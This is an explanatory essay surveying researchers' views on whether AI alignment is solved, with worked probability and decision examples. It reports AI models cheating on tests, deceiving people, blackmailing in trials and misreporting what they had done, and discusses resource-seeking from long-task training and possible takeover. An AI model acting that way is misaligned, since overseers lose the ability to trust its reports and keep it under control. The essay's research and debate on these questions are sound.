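Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, bases his optimism on experience with real models. In early 2025 he was nervous because models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on tests, deceiving people and resorting to blackmail in trials. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports that Anthropic's models became much better aligned between May and November 2025. The company measures alignment by having one AI system try to provoke misconduct and another judge the results. Fairly simple additions to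 the training data reduced blackmail and similar behaviour in its tests to almost nothing.

These are a company's tests of its own models, and they can catch only what the judge recognises. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, similarly thinks that more capable models have become more aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes (*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, 2026). The trend doesn't hold for every model. OpenAI later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done.

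Leike agrees that nobody knows how to align models whose work people can no longer understand. He hopes to avoid tackling that problem directly by building an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it. A commenter on Leike's essay objects that human scientists correct one another because different groups make different mistakes, while closely related models would tend to make the same ones.

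Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, thinks today's models are pretty well aligned but haven't yet posed the hard problems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he writes that in early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophic misalignment at 5–10% from pretraining, 10–15% from reinforcement learning that brings out a bad persona, and 20–25% from reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world. He has since lowered the figure for pretraining to 1–5%. Bad personas have appeared, but they were easy to detect because the models wrote down their intentions. Training on long tasks worries him most. Training an AI to run a business for profit, for example, rewards it for gaining resources and influence. He wrote in 2025 that developers had not yet done much training of this kind.

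How strongly the good behaviour of today's models supports the theory that alignment is easy depends on how likely that behaviour would be if alignment were hard. Suppose someone considers the two theories equally likely. If today's models had a 90% chance of behaving well under the easy theory and a 60% chance under the hard theory, their good behaviour raises the probability of the easy theory from 50% to only 60%. If the chance under the hard theory were 10%, the probability of the easy theory would rise to 90%.

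A commenter on Hubinger's essay argues that the evidence is substantial, because AI has turned out to look human-like rather than like a ruthless optimiser. That should trouble anyone who predicted ruthless optimisation, but it matters less for Hubinger, because he and colleagues argued in early 2023 that pretraining would produce a predictor and not an agent with its own aims.

Hubinger comes close to Soares in expecting that developers will eventually need a training process that works the first time, because they won't be able to check the result reliably. But he wants researchers to learn to predict how training generalises, rather than first develop a complete theory of minds. Part of his approach is to study model organisms, which are models deliberately misaligned in a known way. These are alignment's closest equivalent to Pasteur's dogs. Their value depends on whether an artificial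 fault responds to treatment in the same way as one that arises by itself.

### Deciding with an uncertain probability

A prediction states how likely a disaster is. A decision also depends on what a precaution would cost and how much it would help.

Suppose we know only that the probability of disaster, p, lies between 1% and 30%. A disaster would cost 1,000 units, and a precaution would halve its probability. The expected benefit of the precaution is

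½ × p × 1,000 = 500p

This is 5 units if p is 1% and 150 units if p is 30%. A precaution that costs less than 5 units is therefore worth taking across the whole range, so people who disagree about p can agree to take it. One that costs more than 150 units isn't worth taking anywhere in the range. Between those costs, the answer depends on p. For example, a precaution that costs 50 units is worth taking only if p is above 10%.

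The range alone doesn't settle these middle cases. If we treat every value from 1% to 30% as equally likely, the average is 15.5% and the benefit is 77.5 units, so we should give up 50 units to get it. If we instead treat every doubling as equally likely, so that a value between 1% and 2% is as likely as one between 10% and 20%, the average is about 8.5%. The benefit is then about 43 units, which is too small to justify giving up 50.

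Another rule is to minimise the largest possible regret. Someone who pays 50 units when p is 1% loses 45 more than necessary, while someone who refuses when p is 30% loses 100 more than necessary, so paying is the better choice under this rule. A more cautious person might assume that p is 30% and pay up to 150. These rules reflect different attitudes to risk and provide no evidence about p.

Better understanding is valuable even if it doesn't make AI safer by itself. Suppose p is equally likely to be 1% or 30%. Always taking the 50-unit precaution brings an average gain of 27.5 units. A study that revealed the true value would let us take the precaution only when p is 30%, for an average gain of ½ × (150 − 50) = 50 units. The study would therefore be worth up to 22.5 units if it finished in time.

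Human extinction is much harder to quantify than a loss of 1,000 units. If we call the loss infinite, any precaution with finite drawbacks, even an absurd one, seems worthwhile at any probability above zero. The calculation also has to include dangers that precautions create. Suppose a halt halved the original risk, p, but added one percentage point by driving some development to less careful groups. The halt would raise the total risk from 1% to 1.5% if p were 1%, but would lower it from 30% to 16% if p were 30%.

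Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn like a brain, warns against ignoring a risk because there is a slight chance that it won't happen. He thinks this is even more foolish than Pascal's wager, which he describes as preparing for a risk because there is a slight chance that it will happen.

The level of risk may also depend on what people decide to do about it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Ryan Greenblatt thinks existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. A much higher forecast that assumes little effort would not contradict his.

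### Whether findings about language models will last

Much of the evidence about alignment comes from language models, and Byrnes thinks they are the wrong kind of AI to study. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that superintelligence will come from a learning method more like that of the human cortex. Humans developed all their technology with one basic brain design, as Yudkowsky and Soares also stress, and Byrnes adds that they did it without training data from any outsider. Nobody knows how the cortex learns this way, so at least one powerful learning method is still undiscovered.

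He guesses that a single consumer graphics processor could train such a system to human level, and that getting from its first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. The brain is proof that a powerful learning method of this kind exists, but it is much weaker evidence for these figures.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be dangerous by default. An AI can become capable by imitating people or by searching for actions that bring about outcomes it wants. He thinks language models get almost all their ability from imitation, which also gives them ordinary human restraint but can't take them far beyond human knowledge. To reach superintelligence, developers would have to make language models rely on search or replace them with something that does. He expects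 the result to be ruthless in both cases, unless someone works out how to build in the equivalent of human social instincts. He concludes that the behaviour of today's models is not evidence for or against ASI being ruthless.

A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that a language model could learn through reinforcement to pursue outcomes but keep the human-like goals it began with. Byrnes replies that if a system kept learning by itself for the equivalent of centuries, the influence of its original training would fade. He may be right, but developers could use such a system for alignment research long before then. His claim about imitation is also becoming harder to defend as reinforcement learning takes up more of training. An essay published by OpenAI cites internal results as evidence that present progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly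 drive their own development. Outsiders can't check those results, but if the essay is right, reaching that point may not require a new kind of AI.

Byrnes explains in *Foom & Doom 2* that he is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky about finding a solution. Soares expects a sharp break because he thinks that once a system becomes generally capable, its abilities will carry over to new situations much better than its alignment will. He doesn't base this on brain-like learning.

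Some investors are funding new methods. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that Yann LeCun's AMI Labs, which works on world models, has raised over $1 billion. So has David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build AI that learns from experience without imitating people. Demis Hassabis puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50%.

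In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that a new approach would very likely still use neural networks, and would probably start where language models stopped and progress at the same rate. He estimates when it might arrive using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted T years has a probability of T / (T + t) of lasting at least t more. The transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of a comparable advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. It assumes that we know nothing else about timing.

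Alexander writes about the pace of progress, but steady growth in ability doesn't guarantee that alignment methods will keep working. A reply to *Foom & Doom 1* gives a better reason to expect some continuity in alignment too. It suggests that developers could combine a brain-like method with language models and imitation, which would make the change less abrupt.

If future systems develop gradually from present ones, researchers can test a method claim on each generation before they rely on it for the next. Small risks still accumulate, since a 99% chance of preserving alignment in each generation leaves about a 90% chance of preserving it over ten generations.

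If brain-like systems replace language models, method claims that depend on human text lose their support. These include pessimistic claims about malicious personas and optimistic claims about reading a model's written reasoning. Findings from reinforcement learning should carry over better, because the agents that ran past the coin had never learned from human writing. Arguments about instrumental convergence might also fit the new systems better than language models. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that AI based on neuroscience might be "pretty dangerous". Like Byrnes, he thinks learning from people makes language models safer.

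### Which arguments from ignorance work

If we don't know what goals training will produce, we have equally good reason to doubt a promise that superintelligence will be safe and a 99% forecast of extinction. Nor does our ignorance make the probability of disaster 50%, because treating the possible outcomes as equally likely gives different answers depending on how we list them. Listing "disaster" and "no disaster" gives one half, but listing "AI takeover", "AI-assisted war" and "no disaster" gives two-thirds.

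We can sometimes predict an outcome confidently without understanding everything that produces it, if we know something about the process. We can say that a lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, even without knowing the winning number, because there are many tickets and each is equally likely to win. Pessimists who argue that few possible goals would be good for people also need to know how likely training is to produce each kind of goal, which they can't learn by counting the possibilities. Optimists who expect the next model to behave like the last one need a reason to think that the causes of the last model's behavior will still be present.

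Failing to find evidence of danger is more reassuring when the search was likely to find it. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and tests that never raise false alarms find nothing wrong. If the tests detect 80% of dangerous models, the chance falls to about 8%. If they detect only 10%, it falls to about 28%. Optimists who cite clean tests therefore have to show that the tests could have found the problem, and pessimists who dismiss them have to explain how the tests could have missed it.

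The fictional optimist in Byrnes's essay objects that pessimists can't declare catastrophe the default and leave others to disprove it. That is fair as a rule about evidence, and it applies equally to people who treat safety as the default. A regulator faces a different question, because approving a dangerous system could be far worse than delaying a safe one. Drug regulators require manufacturers to run trials for the same reason, without assuming that a new drug is poisonous.
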